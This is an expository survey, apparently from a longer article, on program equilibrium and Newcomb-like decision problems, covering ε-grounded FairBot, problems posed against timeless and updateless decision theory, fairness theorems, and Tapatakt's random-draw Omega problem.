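Oesterheld is less troubled than Barasz and colleagues by programs that cooperate with CooperateBot. In the AXRP interview, he imagines a player who picks at random between CooperateBot, a program that cooperates only with those that cooperate with CooperateBot, and further programs that each test how a program behaves against the one before. Defecting against CooperateBot could then lower a program's score, because the other programs may be simulating that match. But he says that in a real tournament, where many entrants misunderstand the game, exploiting CooperateBots is probably sensible. He also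 finds PrudentBot's test somewhat makeshift. A programmer wants to know whether the opponent would still cooperate if his own program defected, but PrudentBot tests how the opponent behaves towards DefectBot, which is only indirect evidence of that.

### Simulating with an occasional guess

Proof search works only if the opponent's behaviour has a proof that the program can find. Cooper and colleagues point out that this may be difficult or impossible when the opponent is, for example, a large neural network. A simulation needs no such analysis. In 2019, Oesterheld proposed a simple way to stop the simulation from looping, and Oesterheld gives the resulting program, the ε-grounded FairBot, in this form:

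```
Input: the opponent's source code X
with probability ε:
    output "cooperate"
otherwise:
    run X with my own source code as its input
    output whatever X outputs
```

The number ε is small, say 0.01. When two copies play, the first will probably run the second, which will probably run the first again, and so on. But each run has a probability ε of ending the chain. The chain has *n* runs with probability (1 − ε)^(*n* − 1)·ε, so it has 1/ε runs on average, counting the first. For ε = 0.01, the average is 100 runs, and the chance of more than 1,000 is less than 1 in 20,000. The last run outputs "cooperate" and every earlier run copies that output, so both players' programs cooperate with certainty.

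Now suppose that one player submits the ε-grounded FairBot and the other submits a program that cooperates with it with probability *p*. The deviator's program receives the same input in the simulation as in the real game, so *p* is the same in both. The ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*p*. Since the deviator's payoff is 1 + 2·*a* − *b*, where *a* is the opponent's output and *b* is his own program's, he can expect

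1 + 2(ε + (1 − ε)*p*) − *p* = 1 + 2ε + *p*(1 − 2ε).

If ε is below 1/2, this expected payoff increases with *p* and reaches its maximum of 2 when *p* is 1. Always cooperating is then the best reply, so two ε-grounded FairBots form a program equilibrium. At ε = 1/2, every value of *p* gives 2. Above 1/2, the opponent cooperates unconditionally so often that defecting gives a higher payoff.

For any game with payoffs *k* + *B*·*a* − *c*·*b*, where *k* is a constant, the same calculation gives the condition ε ≤ 1 − *c*/*B*. Oesterheld uses the payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, for which *B* is 3 and *c* is 1, so ε can be at most 2/3. In Lewis's version, the limit is 0.999.

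Unlike DupocBot, the ε-grounded FairBot is slightly exploitable. Against DefectBot it gets 1 − ε on average, and DefectBot gets 1 + 2ε. A smaller ε reduces this loss but makes the chains longer. Filan finds the long chains wasteful, since two copies call each other repeatedly until one happens to stop. Oesterheld replies in the AXRP interview that a clever compiler could detect the pattern and compute the result without running the whole chain.

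### Simulating several players and several rounds

The ε-grounded FairBot resembles tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Other strategies, such as "cooperate until somebody defects, then defect forever", need the whole history, and a program in a three-player game may need to simulate both of the other players. If each run starts two new runs with probability 1 − ε, it starts 2 − 2ε on average, which is more than one for any ε below 1/2, so runs multiply faster than they end.

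Simulating one opponent chosen at random doesn't always help. Cooper and colleagues describe a three-player game in which player 1 has to punish whichever of the other two defects. If a simulation shows player 2 defecting, player 1 can't tell whether player 2 defected first or was punishing player 3.

Their solution makes all the simulations stop together. Each program receives a list of random numbers between 0 and 1 as part of its input and counts how many come before the first one below ε. If ε is 0.05 and the list begins 0.70, 0.40, 0.03, the count is 2. The program then runs every player's program, including its own, on the list without its first number (count 1) and on the list without its first two numbers (count 0). A program whose count is 0 makes an opening move without running any simulations. The nesting therefore never goes deeper than the original count, and the program can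 respond to the simulated moves as it would to the history of a repeated game.

Even so, the same simulations recur so often that the expected running time is infinite if at least two of the programs use an ε below 1/2. If the programs store and reuse each result, the expected time is finite and grows polynomially in 1/ε, as long as the rule for responding to a history is fast to compute.

### What simulation can and cannot sustain

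The payoffs these programs can reach in equilibrium depend on whether they all receive the same random list. Cooper and colleagues prove that if they do, there is an equilibrium for any payoffs that give every player strictly more than his minimax value, including payoffs that players can reach only by coordinating their random choices. For example, the two players in the meeting game from the previous section can get 1.5 each, which Tennenholtz's theorem excludes. Unlike Tennenholtz's theorem, however, the new one doesn't guarantee payoffs exactly equal to the minimax value.

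Without a shared list, each program must use its own random numbers when it simulates the others, so a simulated program may act differently from the real one. This does little harm in additively decomposable games, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0. For these games, Cooper and colleagues prove that their programs can sustain any payoffs strictly above the minimax values that players can reach by randomising independently.

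The programs fail in some other games, and Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces to divide. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects while the others cooperate gets 14, and they get nothing. If two pirates hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9, whatever the third does. With shared randomness, simulating programs can sustain 10 each. Without it, they can't, because pirate 1 can gain by submitting a program that

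1. looks at the random number just after the one that ends the count;
2. defects if that number is below 0.75;
3. cooperates otherwise.

When pirate 2's program simulates this program, all the simulations use the same later number from pirate 2's list. So either every simulated round contains a defection or none does, and the probability that none does is 1/4. The same holds for pirate 3, independently of pirate 2 and of what pirate 1's program really does. The others therefore sometimes fail to punish a real defection.

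The other two pirates' best punishments are for both to hire lawyers or for both to defect. If both hire lawyers whenever they see a defection, two lawyers appear with probability 9/16 and pirate 1 gets 9. Otherwise he gets 14 if his program defects and 10 if it cooperates, which averages 13. His expected payoff is therefore 9·(9/16) + 13·(7/16) = 10.75. If the others respond by defecting instead, it is about 10.66. Both are more than the 10 he would get by cooperating.

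Cooper and colleagues also prove, more generally, that without shared randomness no simulation-based programs can sustain every outcome that Tennenholtz's text-matching programs can. Some other simulation-based programs sustain outcomes that the ones described here cannot, but exactly which outcomes such programs can sustain remains an open question.

### Which programs cooperate with one another

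Programmers who avoid comparing text might choose different methods, but their programs can still cooperate. Oesterheld found that DupocBot, CIMCIC, the ε-grounded FairBot and a slightly modified PrudentBot cooperate in every combination. Each pair is also a program equilibrium if ε is low enough given the payoffs.

DupocBot and the ε-grounded FairBot cooperate with each other despite their very different methods. If DupocBot cooperates, the ε-grounded FairBot does too, whether by its coin toss or by copying. If DupocBot has a proof that the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates, DupocBot cooperates. So if there is a proof that the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates, it cooperates. Löb's theorem then supplies that proof, and both programs cooperate, as if DupocBot were playing a copy of itself.

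PrudentBot must be modified to cooperate with the ε-grounded FairBot, which cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. The original PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent defects against DefectBot. It finds no such proof for the ε-grounded FairBot, so it defects. Oesterheld's version requires only that the opponent defect against DefectBot with probability at least θ, so it cooperates with the ε-grounded FairBot as long as θ is no higher than 1 − ε.

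The table gives the row program's expected payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0. The table's values hold if DupocBot and CupodBot have large length limits, the proof searches in PrudentBot's matches are unlimited, and ε is at most 1/2.

| Row player's program | Against its own copy | Against DupocBot | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
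| DupocBot | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| CupodBot | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| PrudentBot | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| ε-grounded FairBot | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 − ε |

CliqueBot defects against all the others. They defect in return, except for CupodBot, whose response depends on whether it finds a proof, and the ε-grounded FairBot, which cooperates with probability ε.

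## When the predictor simulates a fixed agent and not the player

The programs in the last two sections read or run the opponent's code, so the text a player submits affects the opponent's move. Omega could instead fill the opaque box by running a program he chose without looking at the player's submission, in which case the submitted text has no effect on the box. But if the submitted program is the same as Omega's, both still give the same output, so the player can't take both boxes and also find a million in the opaque one.

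### Two problems for timeless decision theory

*Problematic Problems for TDT* (2012), a post by the user drnickbone on the forum LessWrong, poses two problems of this kind. Both target timeless decision theory (TDT), Yudkowsky's forerunner of functional decision theory. The two theories recommend one-boxing in Newcomb's problem for much the same reason.

In drnickbone's first problem, Omega tells the player that it has already simulated a TDT agent facing this problem. Omega put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if that agent took one box, and nothing if it took two. The transparent box contains $1,000. The payoff is still 1,000 + 1,000,000·*a* − 1,000·*b*, but *a* is now the TDT agent's output, whoever the player is.

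A TDT player concludes that she and the simulated agent will make the same choice. One-boxing therefore gives her $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000, so she takes one box. A player who follows causal decision theory can reconstruct her reasoning, conclude that the opaque box is full, and take both boxes for $1,001,000. If the transparent box held just under $1,000,000, he would get almost twice as much as she does.

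The TDT player can't match the CDT player's payoff by copying him. If TDT recommended taking both boxes in this problem, the simulated agent would have taken both too, and the opaque box would be empty. The simulated agent's choice, *a*, always equals the TDT player's choice, *b*, so she can get only $1,000,000 or $1,000. For the CDT player, *a* is 1 whatever he does. Rewriting herself to follow causal decision theory would help the TDT player only if the simulated agent had no chance to do the same. Otherwise, it would have rewritten itself too and taken both boxes.

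The other problem uses ten numbered boxes, of which the player may take one. Omega simulates the TDT agent many times, finds the box the agent is least likely to take, and puts $1,000,000 there. If several boxes tie, he uses the one with the lowest number. The least likely of ten boxes has a probability of at most 1/10, so the TDT player can't have more than a 10% chance of winning. Her best policy is to pick every box with equal probability, which puts the money in box 1. Anyone else can work this out and take box 1. With a thousand boxes, the TDT player's chance falls to 0.1%.

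Randomising is normally a good defence against a predictor. Suppose there are two boxes, and Omega simulates the player once and puts $100 in the box the simulation did not take. A player who tosses a coin wins half the time, and no other player can do better. In the ten-box problem, the tie-breaking rule removes this protection because the location of the money does not depend on any coin toss.

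*Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (2020) contains a theorem about a similar set-up with *n* boxes. An observer believes that Omega knows her probabilities for another person's choice, and that he has used them to pick a box she gives that person at most a 1/*n* probability of choosing. She must then assign a probability of at least 1 − 1/*n* to the other person choosing badly.

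If Omega is truthful and the simulated agent heard the same announcement, he must have run another simulation before that one, and so on without end. He can avoid the regress by saying that the listener either comes after the simulation or is the simulated agent. A TDT player can't tell which she is, whereas a player of any other type knows that he isn't in the simulation. Some commenters on *Problematic Problems for TDT* thought this unfair because she lacks the information due to what she is, not anything she chose.

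### Sneaky strategies

In a follow-up post, *Sneaky Strategies for TDT*, drnickbone considered how a TDT program might avoid these losses. One strategy is for the program to search for a proof that it is not the simulated agent, take both boxes if it finds one, and otherwise take one box. Omega could make this easy by revealing the simulated agent's full source code, including its memory and its time limit on entering the room. The submitted program would compare that code with its own, using a quine if necessary, and take both boxes unless the two matched exactly. A program that differed from the simulated agent only by an extra comment would therefore take both boxes and get $1,001,000.

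Each program would still lose in the version where Omega simulates it. Omega can also block the strategy by drawing a TDT program at random and keeping the result secret, because no TDT program could prove that it wasn't the one drawn.

The strategy could also lead to worse results in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because TDT programs that treat every variant as an unrelated program might cooperate only with exact copies, as CliqueBot does. A commenter on *Problematic Problems for TDT* argued that TDT programs can avoid this. Suppose Alice and Bob are TDT programs that differ only in a comment giving the program's name, and Omega simulates Alice and reveals her code. The simulated Alice sees her own code, while Bob sees code that differs from his, so his situation is different and he can take both boxes. But if Alice and Bob play a Prisoner's Dilemma, each sees code that matches its own except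 for the name. Their situations are the same in every way that matters, so they make the same decision and cooperate. This works only if the programs can tell which differences in code matter, which CliqueBot can't do.

For the ten-box problem, drnickbone proposed that each TDT program compute a favourite number, either 1 or 2, from its own source code and always take the box with that number. About half of all TDT programs would have each favourite. If the simulated program's favourite is 1, it never takes any of the other nine boxes, so the tie-breaking rule puts the money in box 2. If its favourite is 2, the money goes in box 1. A TDT player who doesn't know which program Omega simulated wins half the time, and players who follow other theories do no better.

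Revealing the simulated program's code defeats this strategy too. A TDT program that recognises the code as its own must go back to picking at random, with a 10% chance of winning. Any other program can take box 1 and be certain to get the money.

The discussion below *Sneaky Strategies for TDT* produced a better strategy for a variant in which the simulated program also sees some other program's code, which changes from one simulation to the next. Each program computes an "unlucky" number from 1 to 10 from its own code. It then follows these rules:

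- If the program whose code it sees has a different unlucky number, it takes the box with that number.
- If the two numbers are the same, it takes that box with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random.

Over many simulations, every program takes the box with its own unlucky number slightly less often than any other box. The money is therefore in the box with the simulated program's unlucky number, and the player wins with probability 0.9 + 0.1(1 − ε), which is close to 1. If Omega instead calculates the simulated program's probabilities for just one piece of input code, a modified strategy wins about 91% of the time.

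A more drastic idea was that TDT programs should never let another theory do better. In the problem with two boxes, they would all take both, and every player would get $1,000. This was meant to help TDT spread faster among competing agents, but a TDT player would give up $999,000 to erase a rival's $1,000 lead.

### The anti-Newcomb problem

In March 2015, another LessWrong contributor posed almost the same problem for updateless decision theory and called it the anti-Newcomb problem. Omega fills the boxes according to what an updateless agent would do in the player's place. An updateless player treats this as the ordinary Newcomb problem, takes one box and gets $1,000,000. A causal decision theorist takes both and gets $1,001,000.

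According to the post, an updateless program gets $1,000 less than a two-boxer because it uses only its code to identify itself and ignores where it came from. It uses a quine to locate itself in the world, and it treats every computation that matches its own code as depending on its decision. Its programmer knows where she installed it and that Omega would have run the same simulation whatever she had submitted, so she would have done best to submit a two-boxer.

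The proposed remedy was for a program to identify itself by its origin. A program called the precursor writes another program, the successor. The successor works out which program the precursor would have done best to write, and then does what that program would do. The precursor can represent a human programmer or an earlier version of an AI that has rewritten itself.

### The precursor and successor equations

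Let A be the successor, P() the program the precursor writes, and U() the resulting payoff. E[U() | X] is the payoff A expects supposing X, averaged over A's uncertainty about the results of calculations it hasn't carried out.

Ordinary updateless decision theory looks for the policy *f* that maximises

E[U() | A(*j*) = *f*(*j*) for every input *j*]

and outputs *f*(*i*), where *i* is the input it actually received. A appears in its own definition, which is why it needs a quine. If Omega runs a copy of A, the supposition that A one-boxes applies to the copy too.

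The simplest change replaces A with whatever program the precursor writes:

E[U() | P()(*j*) = *f*(*j*) for every input *j*]

The program no longer needs a quine. But suppose that Omega's program also chooses by this formula. A successor with enough computing power may suspect that the precursor writes programs of this kind. If so, supposing that the precursor's program takes one box gives the successor reason to think that Omega's program does too. The two programs' choices are then linked again, and in some cases the successor goes back to taking one box.

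The next version removes the link by supposing that the precursor wrote a lookup table, which lists an output for every input:

E[U() | P() = a lookup table for *f*]

The entries in a fixed table are no evidence of what Omega's program will compute, so the successor takes both boxes. But the table would need about 10³⁰ entries even for inputs only 100 bits long. Ordinary updateless decision theory has a similar difficulty because it also searches through complete policies.

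A short program can do the work of a very long table, so the search can run over programs π instead:

E[U() | P() = π]

The best π might, however, be a program that performs this same search, and the search might then never end. The successor therefore spends a fixed time T on the search and the remaining time running the program that it found. To allow for the delay, it supposes that the precursor wrote a program with the same delay:

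E[U() | P() = "wait for time T, then run π"]

This version halts, but it wastes time because it ignores the actual input until the search is over. A cheaper version considers only the input *i* that has arrived and looks for the best output *o*:

E[U() | P() begins with "if the input is *i*, output *o* and stop"]

It fails when the best output for one input depends on the outputs for others. Suppose that two copies receive different inputs and win a prize only if their outputs differ. Neither can coordinate with the other, because the supposition leaves open what the program does with the other input. The last version fills this gap by bringing the quine back:

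E[U() | P() = A with "if the input is *i*, output *o* and stop" added at the start]

The supposed program is now identical to A except for the added line, so A can take into account what it would do with other inputs. Agents that lack access to their own source code, as humans seem to, can't use this version and have to choose from the earlier ones.

### Objections to identifying a program by its origin

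One critic objected that quines let programs cooperate with their copies, and that programs which identify themselves by origin instead would lose this ability. The proposal's author replied that whether they lose it depends on where the copies come from. If two precursors are in symmetric positions, supposing that one writes a cooperating program implies that the other does too, so their successors cooperate. The same implication holds if Omega copied the successor after the precursor wrote it. The version with a time limit can even cooperate with ordinary updateless programs, because the search may select an updateless program as π.

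If two programs match by coincidence, each precursor's choice is unrelated to what the other program does. Both programs then defect, and neither precursor could have done better by writing a cooperating program.

Another dispute concerned a problem in which Omega simulates the correct decision theory, whatever it is. On the precursor view, a program that follows this theory takes both boxes and gets $1,000. Omega's program takes both boxes too, so the opaque box is empty whatever the precursor writes, and a one-boxing successor would get nothing. A critic objected that the correct theory should surely take one box, since $1,000,000 is more than $1,000. The author answered that a program is correct if the precursor could not have earned more by writing a different one. One-boxing fails this test, because if the simulated program takes one box, a two-boxing successor gets $1,000 more. The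 critic compares the theory's possible recommendations and picks the one that pays best, while the author holds Omega's program fixed and compares the programs that the precursor could write.

The equations also raise the problem of logical counterfactuals. A successor with more computing power than its precursor could run the precursor and find out which program it wrote. The successor would then have to reason from suppositions it knew to be false. The author tentatively proposed calculating expectations with only as much computing power as the precursor had.

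In a later comment, the author suggested a way to keep quines. A program can refer to its own code in more than one way, so there are many updateless programs. One may do worse than a causal decision theorist in the anti-Newcomb problem while another does equally well. Bob avoids the problem in the same way when Omega simulates Alice. Both cases have the same limit, because Omega can always simulate the program that is about to play.

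### Whether the problems are fair

The most common complaint about such problems is that they prove too much, since anyone can design a problem in which a given theory wins or loses. A commenter on *Problematic Problems for TDT* imagined a theory that always picks the option that comes first alphabetically. Its followers would do very well if Omega gave them $1,000 and tortured everyone else.

In the post, drnickbone had tried to rule this out by contrasting its problems with one in which Omega leaves the opaque box empty whenever he detects a TDT player, so that the payoff depends on the player's theory. In the post's first problem, Omega doesn't need to know which theory the player follows. He pays $1,000,000 to anyone who takes one box and $1,001,000 to anyone who takes both. The problem therefore meets Yudkowsky's standard for a fair test, under which the payoff may depend only on what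 players do and what others predict they will do. A commenter agreed that it meets the standard but added that it "acts like an unfair test".

A later proof made the argument exact for decision theories that choose by searching for proofs. In this proof, a problem is fair if any two programs that output the same action get the same outcome. For any proof-searching theory T, one can construct a fair problem in which the predictor works out what T would do, then gives the second-best outcome to a player who does the same and the best outcome to a player who does anything else. T gets the second-best outcome in that problem, so no theory of this type is best in every fair problem.

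A companion result gives a weaker kind of optimality. For every provably fair problem, a proof-searching version of updateless decision theory gets the best possible outcome if its proof system includes certain true axioms about which outcome follows from each action. On this account, the original program fails because it can't prove something true about its situation. But adding the axioms makes a new program, and one can construct a problem that defeats it in the same way.

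Skalse (2021), in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, gives a version with simpler boxes. Let XDT be any decision theory that always permits at least one option. The player may take either of two boxes but not both. The transparent box contains $1,000. The opaque box contains $2,000 if XDT forbids taking it and is empty otherwise. The player knows all this.

- If XDT permits only the transparent box, its followers get $1,000, and a player who does the opposite gets $2,000.
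- If it permits only the opaque box, its followers get nothing, and a player who does the opposite gets $1,000.
- If it permits both, the opaque box is empty. A player who always takes the transparent box does at least as well as any follower of XDT, and better than those who take the opaque one.

In Newcomb's problem, a causal decision theorist can reply that one-boxers get more only because Omega gave them a fuller box. Skalse points out that this reply doesn't work here, because the contents of the boxes and the effects of each action are the same for every player. The same is true of the anti-Newcomb problem. Omega also only has to compute what XDT recommends, not what the player will do. That computation must be possible if anyone is to follow XDT.

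A defender of XDT can still argue that its followers face a different problem from everyone else. Players who know which theory they follow can predict their own choices, so followers of different theories hold different beliefs about the situation even when they see the same boxes. Skalse considers this reply plausible, but it would also rule out some familiar comparisons, such as the one between one-boxers and two-boxers in Newcomb's problem. One-boxers and two-boxers who know their own theories have different beliefs about the opaque box, so they wouldn't face the same problem either.

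A defender could also say that XDT is right to recommend the transparent box, since its followers would get nothing if it recommended the other. TDT players can defend one-boxing against drnickbone's Omega in a similar way. Skalse objects that a player who follows another theory and takes the $2,000 doesn't seem to be making a mistake. The rational choice would then depend on which theory the player already follows.

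Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, accept that no theory can earn the most in every problem. They consider it more telling whether a theory's followers ever voluntarily lose money when they could walk away with no loss. In their example, a seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. The seller has put $3 in each box she predicted he wouldn't buy, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. The buyer can't make his choice unpredictable to her by randomising. Buying a box therefore has an expected value of 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25.

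A causal decision theorist buys one anyway. He treats the contents as fixed and knows that at least one box contains money, so he must give at least one of them a probability of 1/2 or more of containing $3. He therefore expects to gain at least $0.50 by buying that box. If the seller offers to cancel the sale for $0.20 the day before, he pays because he foresees that he will otherwise buy a box and lose $0.25 on average, even though he could keep all his money by refusing both offers.

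A TDT player has no such loss in drnickbone's first problem. She gets $1,000,000, and would have gotten $1,000 with any policy of taking both boxes.

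## When the predictor runs a program drawn at random

In drnickbone's problems, Omega simulated agents that followed one particular decision theory. He could instead draw a program at random and run it to decide how to fill the opaque box. The program he draws will almost always be unrelated to the player's. Very rarely, he will draw the program that the player submitted, and he can tell that program that this has happened.

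LessWrong contributor Tapatakt posed this case in April 2025 in *Weird Random Newcomb Problem*. A programmer does best to submit a program that takes both boxes even when it learns that Omega ran its own code. Yet a program that learns this seems to face Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, and so to have good reason to take one box. Tapatakt writes that the problem "temporarily confused several smart people" and suspects, without being sure, that it exposes a flaw in updateless decision theory.

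### The rules

Let P be the set of all programs in some fixed programming language that

- take a pair of integers as input;
- output either "take 1 box" or "take 2 boxes";
- always halt within *M* steps, where *M* is a very large constant;
- contain no unreachable code, meaning instructions that never run on any input.

Without the last condition, P would be infinite, because anyone could pad a program with as many dead instructions as they liked. Let *N* be the number of programs in P. A fixed numbering *n* gives each program its own number from 1 to *N*. Here *a* and *b* stand for the sampled and submitted programs themselves, not for their outputs. The game has four steps:

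1. Omega draws *a* from P, with a probability of 1/*N* for each program.
2. He runs *a* on the input (*n*(*a*), *n*(*a*)).
3. He puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if *a* outputs "take 1 box", and otherwise leaves it empty. The other box always contains $1,000.
4. The submitted program *b*, which is also a member of P, receives (*n*(*b*), *n*(*a*)) and takes one box or both.

The first number in the input is always the running program's own, and the second is the number of the program that Omega drew, so the sampled program always receives two equal numbers. The submitted program receives equal numbers only if *a* and *b* are the same program. Equal numbers therefore imply that Omega drew the running program, but they don't indicate whether its output will be the player's choice or will determine what goes in the box.

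The submitted program receives information about whether it matches the sampled one, but the sampled program receives no information about the submission. When two CliqueBots play each other, by contrast, each reads the other's source code.

### What the programmer should submit

Tapatakt compares p1, a program that takes one box if the numbers are equal and both boxes otherwise, with p2, which always takes both. In effect, p1 is CliqueBot adapted to Newcomb's problem and p2 is DefectBot.

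If Omega draws p1, p1 receives its own number twice and takes one box, so the opaque box is full. A player who submitted p1 then takes only that box, while a player who submitted p2 takes both. If Omega draws p2, the opaque box is empty, and either player takes both boxes.

| Submitted program | Omega draws p1 | Omega draws p2 |
|---|---|---|
| p1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| p2 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

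If Omega draws any other program, p1 and p2 each take both boxes and find the same contents. So p2 never does worse than p1, and it does $1,000 better when Omega draws p1. On average, p2 earns $1,000/*N* more.

Against its own copy, p1 gets $1,000,000 and p2 gets $1,000, but these payoffs come from different draws, so comparing them doesn't show which program is better to submit. When Omega draws p1, the million is there whichever program is playing, and a programmer who submitted p2 gets it too.

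The post stops at these two programs, but a formula for every possible submission follows from the rules. Let *q* be the share of programs in P that take one box on equal input. Then

expected payoff = 1,000,000·*q* + 1,000·Pr(*b* takes both boxes).

The first term comes from the opaque box, which every player takes and which is full with probability *q*. The second comes from the extra $1,000, which only a player who takes both boxes gets. The programmer's choice of a program from P doesn't change which programs P contains, so *q* is the same whichever one she picks. She can raise only the second term, which is largest when *b* always takes both boxes.

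The formula also shows why a perfect match between *a* and *b* helps her so little. The payoff is the sum of a part that depends on *a* and a part that depends on *b*, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, however closely the parts are correlated. The correlation would help only if her choice of program made a full box more likely.

One commenter objected that a programmer who doesn't know the numbering can't calculate her expected payoff, because she can't tell what each program would do with its own number. The commenter is right that she can't calculate the exact payoff, which depends on *q*. But *q* adds the same amount to every program's expected payoff, so it doesn't affect how she ranks them.

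Another commenter found the result unsurprising, because if the draw has nothing to do with the player's program, Omega isn't predicting anything and two-boxing is obviously right. They wondered whether the submission might still have a tiny effect on the draw, as one of the *N* programs in the pool. Tapatakt answered that it has none, because the programmer has to write a program that is already in P, and Omega doesn't add it.

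### A pool of four programs

An example with four programs can illustrate every term of the formula. Suppose P contains one program for each possible policy that depends only on whether the two numbers are equal. In the table, (1,2) means taking one box when the numbers are equal and two when they are unequal. The example follows Tapatakt's rules but is not Tapatakt's own.

| Policy of the submitted program | Chance of taking both boxes | Expected payoff |
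|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 0 | $500,000 |
| (1,2) | 3/4 | $500,750 |
| (2,1) | 1/4 | $500,250 |
| (2,2) | 1 | $501,000 |

Two of the four programs take one box on equal input, so *q* is 1/2 and every submission gets an average of $500,000 from the opaque box. The box is full if Omega draws (1,1) or (1,2), and empty if he draws (2,1) or (2,2).

The program (1,2) gets $1,000,000 when it meets its own copy and $1,000 when it meets (2,2). The program (2,2) gets $1,000 when it meets its own copy and $1,001,000 when it meets (1,2). Over all four draws, (2,2) gets $250 more on average than (1,2), which is $1,000 divided by the number of programs.

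### Three calculations

The programmer's comparison holds P fixed and asks which member to submit. Two-boxing on equal input then wins by $1,000/*N*.

A program that is already running on equal input might instead take it as given that *a* and *b* are the same program. Their outputs then match, so one-boxing wins by $1,000,000 − $1,000 = $999,000.

It might also consider a logical counterfactual from before the draw, supposing that its own code gave a different output on equal input, both when Omega runs it and when the player does. If a two-boxing program one-boxed instead, one more member of P would fill the box, *q* would rise by 1/*N*, and the expected payoff would rise by $1,000,000/*N*. The player would also lose the extra $1,000 in the one draw out of *N* in which his program meets itself. On balance, one-boxing therefore raises the expected payoff by $999,000/*N*.

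| Calculation | Advantage of one-boxing on equal input | With four programs |
|---|---|---|
| Pick a member of a fixed P | −$1,000/*N* | −$250 |
| Take *a* = *b* as given | $999,000 | $999,000 |
| Suppose *b*'s output different in both roles | $999,000/*N* | $249,750 |

The last line is the $999,000 above it multiplied by the chance that Omega draws *b*. These two calculations therefore favor the same choice however large P is, and the programmer's calculation always favors a different one. According to Tapatakt, updateless decision theory follows the programmer's calculation, and functional decision theory recommends taking one box.

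In the pool of four, the supposition turns (2,2) into a second copy of (1,2). Three of the four programs would then fill the box, and the expected payoff would be $750,750 instead of $501,000. No programmer can create that pool, because the rules fix its contents. A commenter who favoured two-boxing made the same objection, saying that the intuition for one-boxing rests on the assumption that a program can increase the number of one-boxers in P by being one. Another commenter remarked that p2, as a running program, could "change logic itself" and one-box despite its source code, but that its programmer couldn't.

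A different difficulty is that taking *a* = *b* as given can mean two things. If the programmer learns that Omega drew p1, Omega isn't a predictor, and she should submit p2 and collect $1,001,000. If she learns that Omega will draw whatever she submits, Omega is a predictor, and she should submit p1, since p2 would leave her with $1,000.

A commenter on Tapatakt's follow-up post, *Lucky Omega Problem*, thought that the whole puzzle came from confusing two similar statements. In terms of boxes, they are:

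- Assuming that Omega always draws the submitted program, the programmer wants a program that takes one box on equal input.
- Assuming nothing of the kind, the programmer wants a program that takes one box on equal input.

The first is true and the second is false, even though the submitted program receives equal input only when Omega has drawn it. The programmer's rule for equal input applies only to that draw, but Omega would have drawn the same program if she had written a different rule.

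### The evil twin

One commenter on *Weird Random Newcomb Problem* argued that even a running program has no real influence over *q*. For every policy a program might follow, Omega is just as likely to draw a program that does the opposite, which the commenter called an evil twin. If *b* takes one box on equal input, its twin takes two, and vice versa. Either way, Omega fills the box if it draws one of the pair and leaves it empty if it draws the other, so one-boxing just makes *b* $1,000 worse off.

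Another commenter worked through the smallest such case, in which P contains only *b* and *c*. Both programs take two boxes on unequal input, but they make opposite choices on equal input.

- If *b* takes one box on equal input, it gets $1,000,000 when Omega draws *b* and $1,000 when he draws *c*, for an average of $500,500.
- If *b* takes both, it gets $1,000 when Omega draws *b* and $1,001,000 when he draws *c*, for an average of $501,000.

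If *b* one-boxes, it gains a million in one draw and loses a million in the other. It might try to keep the gain and avoid the loss by treating its twin differently, but this would make it a more complicated program with its own evil twin, and so on forever. The commenter saw the same structure in commitment races, in which each party tries to bind itself before the others do.

It is harder to say whether the twin's output really changes with *b*'s. In the two-program example it does, because the example defines *c* as the opposite of *b*, whatever *b* is. But if *c* is just another text in P, one can suppose that *b* gave a different output without changing *c*, which restores the advantage of $999,000/*N*.

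The commenters didn't put this disagreement into a formula, but it has a simple one. Suppose that when the output of *b* changes, the outputs of *s* programs (including *b*) change in the same direction and those of *t* programs change in the opposite direction. The advantage of one-boxing on equal input is then

(1,000,000·(*s* − *t*) − 1,000)/*N*.

If *b* changes alone, this is $999,000/*N*. If every program that changes has a twin, *s* equals *t* and the result is −$1,000/*N*, as in the programmer's calculation. The result depends on whether *s* is larger than *t*, which the rules of the game don't determine. Answering that requires a theory of logical counterfactuals, and nobody has a complete one.

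A program that contains the whole of *b*, runs it, and outputs the opposite clearly belongs in the count. In *Lucky Omega Problem*, Tapatakt treats the worry about being inside such a program as an unintended flaw and changes the draw to reduce it. In the changed version, Omega strongly favours simple programs, and the programmer writes her code as compactly as she can. A program that contains *b* is longer than *b*, so Omega draws it less often. This remedy is limited because a copy of *b* with its two outputs swapped is as short as *b*, so Omega draws it about as often.

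*Lucky Omega Problem* notes, however, that many programs in the pool would use the same decision procedure as the submitted one. If these outnumbered the reversed programs by a thousandth of P, one-boxing would add about $1,000 to the expected payoff.

The programmer's own conclusion does not depend on twins, because P contains p1, p2 and every twin of either, whichever of them she submits. Twins matter only to someone who supposes that a given program could have had a different output.

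### When every program's winnings count

The commenter who described the evil twin also thought that the answer depends on whose money matters. Suppose Omega runs the experiment once with each of the *N* programs in P as the submission, and makes a new draw each time. He draws a given program about once on average across these games, and whenever he does, it receives equal input. That program is the submission in only one game, where it has a 1/*N* chance of receiving equal input. A program that receives equal input is therefore almost certainly determining what some other player will find in the box.

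If the program cares equally about everybody's winnings, it should take one box, which gives a million to the player whose prize depends on its choice. If it wants to finish ahead of the others, it should take both, because doing so almost certainly withholds the million from another player.

If a program takes one box on equal input instead of two, and all other outputs stay the same, every player's expected payoff, including the program's own, rises by $1,000,000/*N*. The program also loses an expected $1,000/*N*, because it gives up the transparent box when it meets itself.

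| What the program cares about | Effect of one-boxing on equal input |
|---|---|
| Its own winnings | $999,000/*N* |
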